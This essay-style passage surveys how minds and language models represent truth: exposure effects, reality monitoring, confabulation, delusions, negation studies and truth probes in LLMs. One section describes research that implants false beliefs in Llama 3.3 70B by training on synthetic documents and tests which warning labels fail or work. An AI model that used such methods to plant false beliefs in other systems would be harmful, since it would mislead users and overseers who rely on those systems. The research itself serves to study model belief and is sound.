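- In a true-or-false quiz, people might later have adjusted their answers to match their earlier ones.
- In the next experiment, people only rated how interesting the statements were, so they had no earlier verdict to defend. The effect was larger.
- In the last, people chose which of two statements an average person would find more believable. The researchers reminded them each time that the statements could be false, and checked that they had understood. The effect was smaller, and in a secondary analysis that grouped the answers simply as true or false, the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero.

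Mikell and Powell conclude that merely encountering an idea leads people to believe it to some degree. Their results are good evidence that exposure affects more than familiarity, because participants drew inferences from what they had read. The results are weaker evidence for the Spinozan order. In the quiz, participants judged 72 percent of the statements true when they first saw them. Many participants may have assessed a statement, found it plausible and then believed it, as the Cartesian model allows. Others may have remembered the statement but forgotten that it came from an unreliable list.

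### Language models trained on claims labelled false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on language models in *Believe It or Not*. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as fact, and trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022. Others contradicted basic science, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

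After training on documents that carried no warning, the models usually did more than repeat the claims. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, 100 degrees too hot, could apply it when writing code for a smart oven. The models also maintained most of the plausible claims through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions.

Slocum and colleagues then put a warning at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version also identified which parts were false. Neither warning made much difference for the plausible claims, and the trained models still gave answers that agreed with these false claims when questioned without the warning. The warnings did weaken the models' acceptance of claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Yet when the researchers asked models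 directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warnings and recognised that the documents were false.

Only one kind of label reliably prevented the models from adopting the claims. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations in which they first told the model that the following facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer affirmed the claims. The same instruction worked less well at the top of a document.

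These results resemble the human ones in that a label the reader can understand does not always stop a false claim from influencing later answers, and prior knowledge gives some protection. But the causes are probably different. Gilbert's participants saw each sentence once, and the effect depended on a distraction just after the label appeared. The models were trained, without interruption, on thousands of documents that elaborated on the same claim. Training makes a text more probable even when a warning precedes it, and the model does not have to believe the text first.

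The difference between reading and training also matters for truth tags. A model reading a labelled document can use the label to judge it. After training, the claim still affects the model's answers, but the label mostly does not. Similarly, a person may remember a story but forget that it came from a satirical website. The models' behaviour is therefore closer to forgetting a source than to Spinozan belief, which is supposed to arise at the moment of understanding.

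The instruction to pretend worked more like the scope operators that Cosmides and Tooby propose for human minds, in that the model could use a claim within the pretence without affirming it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed only how the model plays a role, not its ordinary answers. Their evidence is behavioural, and a simpler explanation is possible. The instruction already contained the false account, so the model could predict much of each conversation from the instruction, and training may therefore have changed less of what the model says without it. Detailed warnings in documents also summarised the false account but did not stop the model from affirming it, so this can be at most part of the explanation.

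## How the brain separates the real from the imagined

A person can picture a couch turning in a doorway to judge whether it will fit, but this helps only if she doesn't mistake the imagined couch for a real one. Psychologists call the ability to tell real events from imagined ones reality monitoring, and it is the best candidate so far for a dedicated truth mechanism in the brain.

The couch example comes from *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026), which argues that people risk confusing imagination with reality because they imagine with the same brain systems they use to perceive. A separate system for imagining would remove the risk, but it would have to duplicate everything perception has learned about how objects look and move. Copying only the image would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game cannot show what happens next.

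Reusing the perceptual system for imagination takes fewer resources than having a separate system, but activity in it could then come from the eyes or from the imagination. Imagined scenes usually contain less detail than perceived ones, and people often control them deliberately. Neither clue is fully reliable, because some imagined scenes are detailed, some arise involuntarily, and people also control perception when they pay attention. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain must weigh several clues together.

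### A threshold for reality

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the pictures. Her result suggested that people discount what they see when it matches what they intend to imagine.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this idea against two others. Online participants imagined tilted stripes while watching flickering visual noise, and rated how vivid their imagery was. On the last trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared without warning, either at the same angle as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Participants rated their imagery again, and only then learned that the stripes might have been real and said whether they thought so. Each participant did only one trial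 with real stripes, because people who know that real images may appear start looking for them.

The three models made different predictions:

- If seeing and imagining produce separate signals, the angle of the imagined stripes should make no difference.
- If people discount what they intend to imagine, they should call the stripes real less often when the angles match.
- If the two signals mix, they should call the stripes real more often when the angles match, and those who do so should also report more vivid imagery.

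In the mixing model, the strength of the experience is

s = x + v,

where x is the signal from the eyes and v is the signal from the imagination. A person judges the stripes real if s exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, the real stripes contribute 7 and the imagery contributes 4. If the angles match, the total is 11 and the stripes seem real. If they don't match, the imagery adds nothing to the signal for the real stripes, which stays at 7.

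The results fitted the mixing model. When the angles matched, 41 percent of participants judged the stripes real, compared with 25 percent when they did not. In the matching condition, participants who judged the stripes real had rated their imagery as more vivid on average than the others had (3.12 against 2.16). Participants might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the real stripes instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people and no real stripes. Again, those who wrongly thought they had seen real stripes reported more vivid imagery than the rest (2.80 against 2.29).

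### A reality signal in the fusiform gyrus

Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues then looked for this combined signal in the brain in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, they scanned 26 people as they looked for faint diagonal stripes in visual noise, which were present half the time. Participants also imagined stripes, either in the same direction as the ones they were looking for or at right angles to them. They reported whether real stripes were present and how vivid their imagery was.

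Participants more often reported seeing real stripes when they were imagining the same stripes, even if the screen showed only noise. They also rated their imagery as more vivid when matching stripes were on the screen, as Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes.

The signal appeared in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces. Activity there reflected the combined strength of what participants saw and what they imagined. The stronger the activity, the more likely participants were to judge the stripes real, whether it came from seeing or imagining. Changes in this activity from trial to trial predicted when a participant would confuse imagery with perception.

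Activity in a network of frontal regions represented the yes-or-no judgement and interacted with the fusiform signal. One of these regions, the anterior insula, became more active when the fusiform gyrus did. The researchers suggest that the insula compares the fusiform signal with the threshold.

Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, a commentary on the study, likewise describe higher brain regions as monitoring specific signals in the fusiform gyrus. Psychologists often measure metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, by asking people how confident they are. But Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) reported in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* that people's confidence does not reveal when they have mistaken an imagined pattern for a real one, so confidence ratings would not have helped here.

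The scans do not show that the fusiform signal causes the judgement. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her team planned to test this by stimulating the region, which is technically very difficult. It is also unclear how the fusiform gyrus and the insula are connected, and whether the result extends from stripes to faces or whole scenes. Activity in the insula cannot by itself mean "real", because the insula was more active when people rejected a statement in the first scanning study of belief, by Harris and colleagues.

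### Is the reality signal a truth tag?

The fusiform signal is the strength of the same activity that represents the stripes, so it cannot be a truth tag, which would have to be separate from that activity. The frontal judgement is a better candidate, because it has two values and seems to guide what people report.

But judging whether something is real or imagined differs from judging whether a belief about it is true or false. Someone can imagine her kitchen accurately. Someone who sees a straight stick in water perceives a real stick but may wrongly believe it is bent. Many propositions, such as that inflation rose last year, have no sensory signal whose strength a brain could measure.

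The judgement can still count as a tag even though vivid imagery causes errors. The errors show that the mechanism uses signal strength as a proxy for whether something is there. Signal strength is normally a good guide, but less so for people with vivid imaginations. In the experiment without stripes, participants who made the mistake had also reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials.

People can also disbelieve an experience that seems real. A lucid dreamer, for example, has convincing experiences but knows she is dreaming. Dijkstra suggests that people who imagined a pink elephant very vividly would probably still not take it for real, because they know there are no pink elephants. The reality signal is therefore one input to belief, and other knowledge can override it.

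Memory seems to work in a similar way. The psychologist Marcia Johnson, who named reality monitoring, held that mental experiences carry no tags marking them as real or imagined. In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Jon Simons explained her view that people judge where a memory came from by its features. For instance, they expect memories of real events to contain more perceptual detail and memories of imagined events to contain more traces of their own thinking.

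Even without tags, reality monitoring plausibly counts as regulation for truth. Shah and Velleman allow such regulation to be automatic, and this process helps to prevent an imagined tiger from producing the belief that a tiger is in the room. It may also adapt to circumstances. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants, who rarely encountered projected pictures, needed stronger evidence before they took an image to be real. Even if the process exists to keep people from running away from imaginary tigers, and not to give them true beliefs, it can do so only by responding to whether a tiger is there. Its main limitation is that it does not check beliefs such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

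### Memories that do not belong to the present

A retired psychiatrist hospitalized after a ruptured aneurysm was convinced that she worked at the hospital, and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes both women as confabulating, which means making false statements without intending to deceive. They also acted on what they said, although nothing around them supported it.

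Unless they have dementia or general confusion, patients like these have damage to the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets, or to areas directly connected with it. Schnider proposes that this region filters memories by checking whether they belong to the present. Damage to a nearby region made the patients studied by Asp and colleagues credulous.

He and his colleagues tested this with a series of pictures. Suppose one of them shows a bicycle. In the first run, participants say "yes" to the bicycle only if they have already seen it, so they just need to notice whether it looks familiar. In the second run, they see the same pictures and say "yes" only if the bicycle has already appeared in that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to sense which memories belong to the current run.

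Healthy people find this task easy, and patients with severe memory loss who do not confabulate get no worse from run to run. Confabulating patients increasingly said "yes" to pictures that had not yet appeared in the current run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. The more such errors they made, the more confused they were about the date, the place and their own situation. As individual patients regained the ability to do the task, they stopped confabulating.

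Recordings of electrical activity in healthy people suggest when the filter operates. Pictures making their first appearance in the second run produced a distinctive response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition came only after 400 to 600. Schnider infers the following sequence:

1. A memory or thought comes to mind.
2. If it does not belong to the present, the orbitofrontal cortex briefly prevents it from activating wide areas of the cortex.
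3. The person recognises the memory and stores it again, now labelled as reality or fantasy.

When the filter fails, the brain treats every thought as if it concerned the present. Schnider traces the filter to an older ability to abandon expectations that no longer come true. In monkeys, this part of the cortex contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward does not arrive. In another test, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned this as well as other patients with memory loss, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. This difficulty would explain why the psychiatrist never learned from her patients' absence.

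This is closer to a truth tag than anything in the fusiform gyrus, because the label is separate from the memory's content and affects whether the person later remembers an event as something that happened or something she only thought about. Like the false tags of Asp and colleagues, the early signal marks only the exceptions, but it tracks relevance to the present rather than truth. The psychiatrist really had spent years seeing patients, so her memories could be true of the past while misleading her about the present. The label is also inferred from the early signal, since the picture task did not test how people stored each memory afterwards.

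Schnider's account explains only some confabulation. Many patients give false answers in conversation without acting on them, and most of these patients have an intact filter. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, patients who confabulate do not usually invent an answer when asked something nobody would remember, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. This is evidence against an older theory that they invent answers to hide gaps in their memory.

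Only a minority of people with orbitofrontal injuries have prolonged confusion about what is real, and virtually all of them eventually recover, though it can take many months. Other tissue may therefore be able to take over the filtering. Schnider acknowledges that his task predicts confusion less well when researchers choose patients by diagnosis without matching them for severity of memory loss.

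### Delusions and the second factor

A person with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. Most people have a stronger involuntary bodily response to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. People with this delusion do not, and *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes this as the likely origin of their belief. A man may recognise his wife's face yet feel that something is wrong, and the idea of an impostor would explain the feeling.

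The missing response alone does not explain why he accepts such an unlikely idea. Some people lose the same response and conclude only that they are ill, or that their partner no longer feels like their partner. In *Delusional belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2010) therefore argue that a delusion about a single theme needs two factors: something that brings the idea to mind, here the missing response, and a failure to reject it. In *Belief, delusion, hypnosis, and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, Coltheart, Cox and colleagues attribute the second factor to a system dedicated to evaluating beliefs, which they locate in the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe.

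The brain may have a general mechanism for checking beliefs, not only one for images or memories. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy* cites some supporting evidence from stroke patients with Capgras and similar delusions. Their injuries were connected to one area involved in familiarity and to another, in the right frontal lobe, that responds when expectations fail. But responding to a failed expectation is only part of evaluating a belief.

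The main criticism of the theory is that some patients with delusions still seem able to evaluate beliefs. In a case described in 1979, doctors asked a man with Capgras delusion what he would think if someone else told him his story. He replied, "I would find it extremely hard to believe." Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*, argue that a damaged evaluation system should have prevented him from recognising that his story was implausible. They add that some patients give up their delusions after considering evidence against them, which is hard to explain if brain damage has removed the ability to evaluate beliefs. They accept that neither point refutes the theory, because the system might be only partly damaged, or the man might be able to judge a story's plausibility but fail to apply that judgement to his own belief.

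Researchers have also had trouble finding the second factor in tests of reasoning. In one task, people watch beads being drawn from a hidden jar and decide whether it holds 85 black and 15 white beads or the reverse. People with schizophrenia decide after fewer beads than healthy people. However, *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* (Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna, 2016) cites a long series of studies in which researchers struggled to link this haste to the presence or severity of delusions. Schizophrenia also differs from Capgras delusion after a brain injury, so the task is at best an indirect test of Coltheart's theory.

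Sullivan-Bissett defends a one-factor theory, in which delusions arise when a person with normal reasoning tries to explain a very strange experience. She has to explain why others with the same experience do not become deluded, but people with undamaged reasoning often draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

### Belief when checking fails

The psychiatrist acted on her conviction, which on most theories is good evidence that it was a belief. If Schnider is right, she held it because a check that would normally have stopped it had failed, so a belief can exist without passing that check.

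Delusions support this less clearly. They are cases of failed checking only if the two-factor theory is correct, and philosophers disagree about whether they are beliefs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Delusion*, most researchers agree that people revise beliefs in response to evidence, but delusions often resist evidence. Someone who defines belief by how it is regulated might also deny that the psychiatrist's conviction was a belief, but would then need another name for the state that made her leave the room to look for her patients.

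The failures in these patients were limited, so they don't show that a creature could have beliefs with no checking at all. The lawyer still knew what a court was and that lawyers need files, and the man with Capgras delusion could still recognise an implausible story. Many of their other beliefs presumably remained open to correction.

If a person lost all such checks, every memory, daydream and supposition would guide her actions as if it described the present. She might set the table for guests she had only imagined, then leave for a job she gave up years ago. On Velleman's account, nothing would distinguish her beliefs from her imaginings. Davidson's interpreter could not work out what she believed, because her words and actions would no longer have a stable relation to her surroundings. None of the patients comes close to this condition, so their cases cannot show whether a person in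 it would still have beliefs.

A mind needs reality monitoring only if it can represent things as other than they are. An animal that never imagines anything or recalls the past has no imagined or remembered events to mistake for present ones.

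## Negation as a test of truth representation

Reality monitoring does not extend to general claims such as "A robin is a bird". If a brain or a language model marks such claims as true, researchers must distinguish that mark from other things that usually accompany truth, the most troublesome of which is association between words. "Robin" is more closely associated with "bird" than with "tree", so a signal that separates "A robin is a bird" from "A robin is a tree" might reflect either truth or association. Adding "not" can distinguish the two, because it reverses the truth of a sentence but leaves the associations between its other words almost unchanged.

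| Sentence | Are the words associated? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | Yes | Yes |
| A robin is a tree | No | No |
| A robin is not a bird | Yes | No |
| A robin is not a tree | No | Yes |

The signal for "A robin is not a tree" should resemble the signal for "A robin is a bird" if it tracks truth, or the signal for "A robin is a tree" if it tracks association.

### The brain's response to unexpected words

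The N400 is a negative change in voltage, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. Every content word produces one, and it is larger when the word is unexpected, such as "socks" in "He spread the warm bread with socks". It can also look like a response to falsehood. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) describes an experiment in which the N400 was larger when people read that Dutch trains are white than when they read that the trains are yellow, which is true.

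Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, used negation to test what the brain response depends on. They showed people simple sentences one part at a time and asked whether each was true. Among affirmative sentences, the false ones produced the larger negative response, but among negated sentences, the true ones did. "A robin is not a tree" therefore produced a response similar to that for "A robin is a tree". Fischler and colleagues concluded that a reader first understands the claim without the negation, compares it with what she knows, and only then applies the "not".

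Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the sentences were the problem. People normally use negation to correct something a listener might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish", but "A robin is not a tree" corrects a belief hardly anyone holds. They wrote sentences in which the negation was either natural or pointless, and had 30 students rate them for truth and naturalness. They analysed recordings from 24 other students, who read the sentences without having to judge whether they were true.

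| Sentence | With proper equipment, scuba-diving… | Bulletproof vests… |
|---|---|---|
| "very safe" (true) | Small N400 (naturalness 4.02 out of 5) | Small N400 (4.02) |
| "very dangerous" (false) | Large (1.38) | Large (1.13) |
| "not very dangerous" (true) | Small (3.90) | Large (1.93) |
| "not very safe" (false) | Large (1.36) | Large (1.26) |

For the scuba-diving sentences, the N400 was smaller when the sentence was true, with or without a negation. But it was large for the statement that bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous, which the raters considered plainly true, so truth alone does not keep the N400 small. Across all eight conditions, the response was small only where the raters found the sentence natural. Because the raters were told to rate every false sentence as unnatural, their ratings cannot fully separate naturalness from truth.

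Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether natural or useful negation is enough to make the N400 sensitive to "not". In *Informative use of "not" is N400‐blind*, Palaz, Rhodes and Hestvik (2020) had people guess the meanings of invented words. A sentence such as "A crilge is not a fish" (an example from the University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation*) could correct a wrong guess, yet the "not" still did not affect the N400.

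Predictability may explain the conflict. Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, asked people to compare sentences with pictures and varied how many continuations the context left open. False sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones when one continuation was highly predictable, but true sentences produced the larger N400 when no clear prediction was possible. Both patterns held for affirmative and negated sentences.

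The newest result fits this explanation. In Farshchi (2026), *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, people read about a patient in a deep sleep after surgery. The N400 was larger for "the patient was not asleep" than for "the patient was not awake". Association is an unlikely cause because "asleep" and "awake" are about equally related to the topic. The readers must have taken the "not" into account by the time they reached the adjective. But the true word was also the predictable one, and the results so far come from only 15 people.

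A later response may be a better candidate for a truth signal. In *Validating the truth of propositions*, Wiswede and colleagues found a negative voltage shift between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word that was larger for false sentences than for true ones. In the same experiment, the N400 varied with the mismatch between words. According to Haase and colleagues, the later response began at about 500 milliseconds for affirmative sentences and 800 for negated ones, as expected if "not" takes extra time to process. It appeared only in people asked to judge whether the sentences were true, so it might reflect people preparing to answer "false" rather than an evaluation the brain makes of every claim it reads.

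### A language model that ignored "not"

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on affirmative and negated sentences. BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence, such as "A robin is a ___", but in none of the negated ones, such as "A robin is not a ___". "Bird" was among its most probable completions with or without "not".

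The larger version of BERT preferred the true completion in every negated case when the sentences were more natural, but again in none when they were less natural. The resemblance to the N400 is striking, but the test was small. Every percentage Ettinger reported for these sentences is a multiple of 12.5, which suggests about eight sentences per condition. The test also measured what BERT predicted, and people probably rarely write sentences like "a robin is not a tree" in the ordinary text used to train it.

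### Probes that failed on negated statements

Researchers can use a probe to look for truth in a model's activations even when the model's predictions are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b, using affirmative statements about subjects such as animals and cities. They tested the probes on statements about scientific facts and on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 0.5.

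| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still did little better than chance, even though they had seen every fact in its affirmative form and many examples of negation. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in affirmative statements rather than truth itself.

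The scores also show that the probe did not entirely ignore the word "not". A probe that did would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, and would have scored about 0.17 at the last layer, well below the actual 0.408. Negation evidently changed the activations the probe was reading, but did not reliably reverse its output.

### A general truth direction and one that flips

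Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this kind of failure with two truth directions. A general direction always points from false statements to true ones. The other, which they call polarity-sensitive, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

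Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, t_G is the general direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

To see how a probe can misclassify statements, suppose a model has only two activations. Let μ be (0, 0), t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 1). Every statement is then at the point (τ, τ·p). A probe classifies a statement as true when a weighted sum of its two activations is positive.

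| Statement | Position | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

All three probes classify the affirmative statements perfectly, so affirmative training data give no reason to prefer one over another. Only the probe with weights (1, 0) also works on the negated statements. The one with weights (1, 1) cannot separate the true one from the false one, and the one with weights (1, 2) gets both wrong. A probe that relies more on the polarity-sensitive direction than on the general one can therefore score below chance on negated statements, as most of the probes trained on LLaMA 30b did.

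The second activation is 1 for both statements about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Australia, so it records whether the statement would be true without the "not". Fischler and colleagues thought readers make this comparison first. In sentences this simple, the activation is also hard to distinguish from one that records only an association between the two place names.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements on six topics, mainly in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is reversed. The general direction scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. When they tested on a topic left out of training, the general direction still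 scored close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in Gemma and Mistral models, and the general direction also worked on German sentences and on claims joined by "and" or "or".

### Where in the model the general direction appears

*Truth is Universal* examined only the twelfth layer of Llama 3. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated statements almost perfectly backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, but correctly in the middle layers.

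The balance between the two directions changed across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition between layers. The model seems to represent first whether the words fit together and only later whether the whole sentence is true. This is roughly the order in which the N400 and the later response appeared in people judging truth.

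This does not explain why the probes on LLaMA 30b failed, since they read some of its last layers. The model's age may matter more. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did no better than chance on any topic in Llama 2 7B, but they beat chance on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues argue that the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes. If so, LLaMA 30b may have had only piecemeal truth tags, which record the truth of affirmative and negated claims in different ways. But beating chance is a low standard, and probing different layers might have changed some results.

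### Negation in recent models

A model can have accurate activations and still give wrong answers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which the models sometimes completed with "bird". On negated prompts, the models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one only 45 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 97 percent on affirmative prompts. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95 percent of cases, but often not far enough.

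The researchers traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the prompt. When they stopped those layers from moving information between most of the words, the models' best accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent. The models were therefore able to handle negation better than their ordinary answers showed.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested six open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They negated questions that a model had answered correctly, asking, for example, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52 percent. The open models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

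This result is weak evidence about whether the models distinguish truth from falsehood. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that anyone would naturally ask them. A model might answer "Madrid" because the "not" in such a question is most likely a mistake, and still reject the statement that Madrid is not the capital of Spain. Right answers are equally hard to interpret. When the models did change their answer, they mostly weakened the original one and strengthened a favourite alternative of the same type, such as Paris, which a model can do without marking any claim as false.

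Yoon and colleagues contrast this process with human negation. They think people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. However, Nieuwland and Kuperberg, whom they cite among others for this view, found that readers can take a natural negation into account straight away.

### What a failed signal shows

The N400 failed as a measure of truth in Fischler and colleagues' experiment, even though the participants could tell whether a robin is a tree and pressed a button to give their answer. The failure shows only that one brain response, measured within half a second of a word, follows something other than truth. Whatever enabled the participants to answer correctly must have occurred elsewhere in the brain or later.

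A probe's failure is harder to interpret because a probe depends partly on its training data. The N400 occurs whether or not anyone measures it, but training a probe only on affirmative statements can produce the wrong direction even when a better one exists, as the worked example shows. Bürger and colleagues found a better direction in several models once they included negated statements, but nobody has shown that the general direction exists in LLaMA 30b. People's answers independently establish that they can tell true from false, but since a model's answers are themselves in dispute, a failed probe could mean either that the model represents truth elsewhere or that it doesn't represent truth at all.

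A failed search for a truth representation is some evidence that none exists, and stronger evidence if the search would probably have found one. Most researchers who probe models have looked only for linear patterns at the end of a sentence. They could miss a representation that is spread over several words or that no single direction captures.

Passing the test is not conclusive either, because negation also reverses whether most people would accept a statement. A direction that sorts negated statements correctly might therefore represent common opinion, just as an N400 that varies with truth in a natural sentence might reflect what the reader expected.

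## Internal representations of truth in language models

The general truth direction that Bürger and colleagues found is a candidate for a truth tag, but passing the negation test does not establish that it is one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging such candidates by four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think it is more helpful to call a representation belief-like the better it meets them.

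The criteria are not a general theory of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many accounts of belief require no internal representation of truth, and that people explained one another's actions by their beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They look inside language models for practical reasons. Researchers can measure how probable a person thinks an event is by offering bets, but a language model cannot receive a payout and may not value one. Researchers can, however, read and change every activation in the model. The lack of good behavioural evidence was a stronger reason to look inside models that only produced text than it is for systems that can also run code and look things up.

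### Accuracy

A representation is accurate if what researchers decode from it is mostly right about claims the model should get right. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain success. If a model answered questions well while its supposed beliefs were mostly false, something else would have to explain its answers.

They considered a weaker requirement, that the representation be reasonable given the model's training text. After all, someone who controlled that text could fill it with falsehoods, and a sensible reader would believe them. They rejected this requirement because it is hard to test. Nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet.

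Probes usually meet the criterion on simple statements, but their accuracy varies by subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on subjects left out of training, the probes on LLaMA 30b correctly classified 97 percent of statements about capitals but only 72 percent of those about animals. The 97 percent overstates how well the probes generalize, because the training statements about cities overlapped with those about capitals.

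Results are better in newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) reports on a single truth direction fitted to Qwen3-32B and tested, without refitting, on 200 new statements in each of 15 models, including fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B. The direction usually ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the cut-off was set so that only 1 percent of false statements passed as true, typically only half of the true statements passed.

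In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to a range of models. They probed the main activations and individual attention heads, the units that move information between words. Accuracy was high in the large models.

Accuracy alone cannot show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can train and test it only on claims whose truth they are sure of, and many other properties fit those claims equally well. Levinstein and Herrmann list examples such as "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by most Westerners". They compare the problem to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which may learn to recognise the ground and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Researchers can check for that error with photographs of cows on beaches, but it is much harder to collect claims that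 are certainly true and that textbooks, experts and the public all reject.

### Coherence

A coherent representation of truth is consistent across related claims. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is in France", it should assign about 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". It should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, because they describe the same situation. It should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

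Herrmann and Levinstein ask for coherence partly because theories of rational belief require it, and partly because a measurement that changes with the wording is unreliable. They also doubt that a system whose judgments conflicted everywhere would have a view of the world to measure.

Because researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true, Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) used it to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

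1. Researchers write pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. They run both statements through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. They adjust the activations to remove the average difference between plain and negated statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "not".
4. They train a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart.

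Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the probe is from this goal. If the probe gives the plain statement the probability p₊ and the negated one p₋, the loss for the pair is

L = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by assigning 0.5 to everything.

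| Plain statement (p₊) | Negated statement (p₋) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
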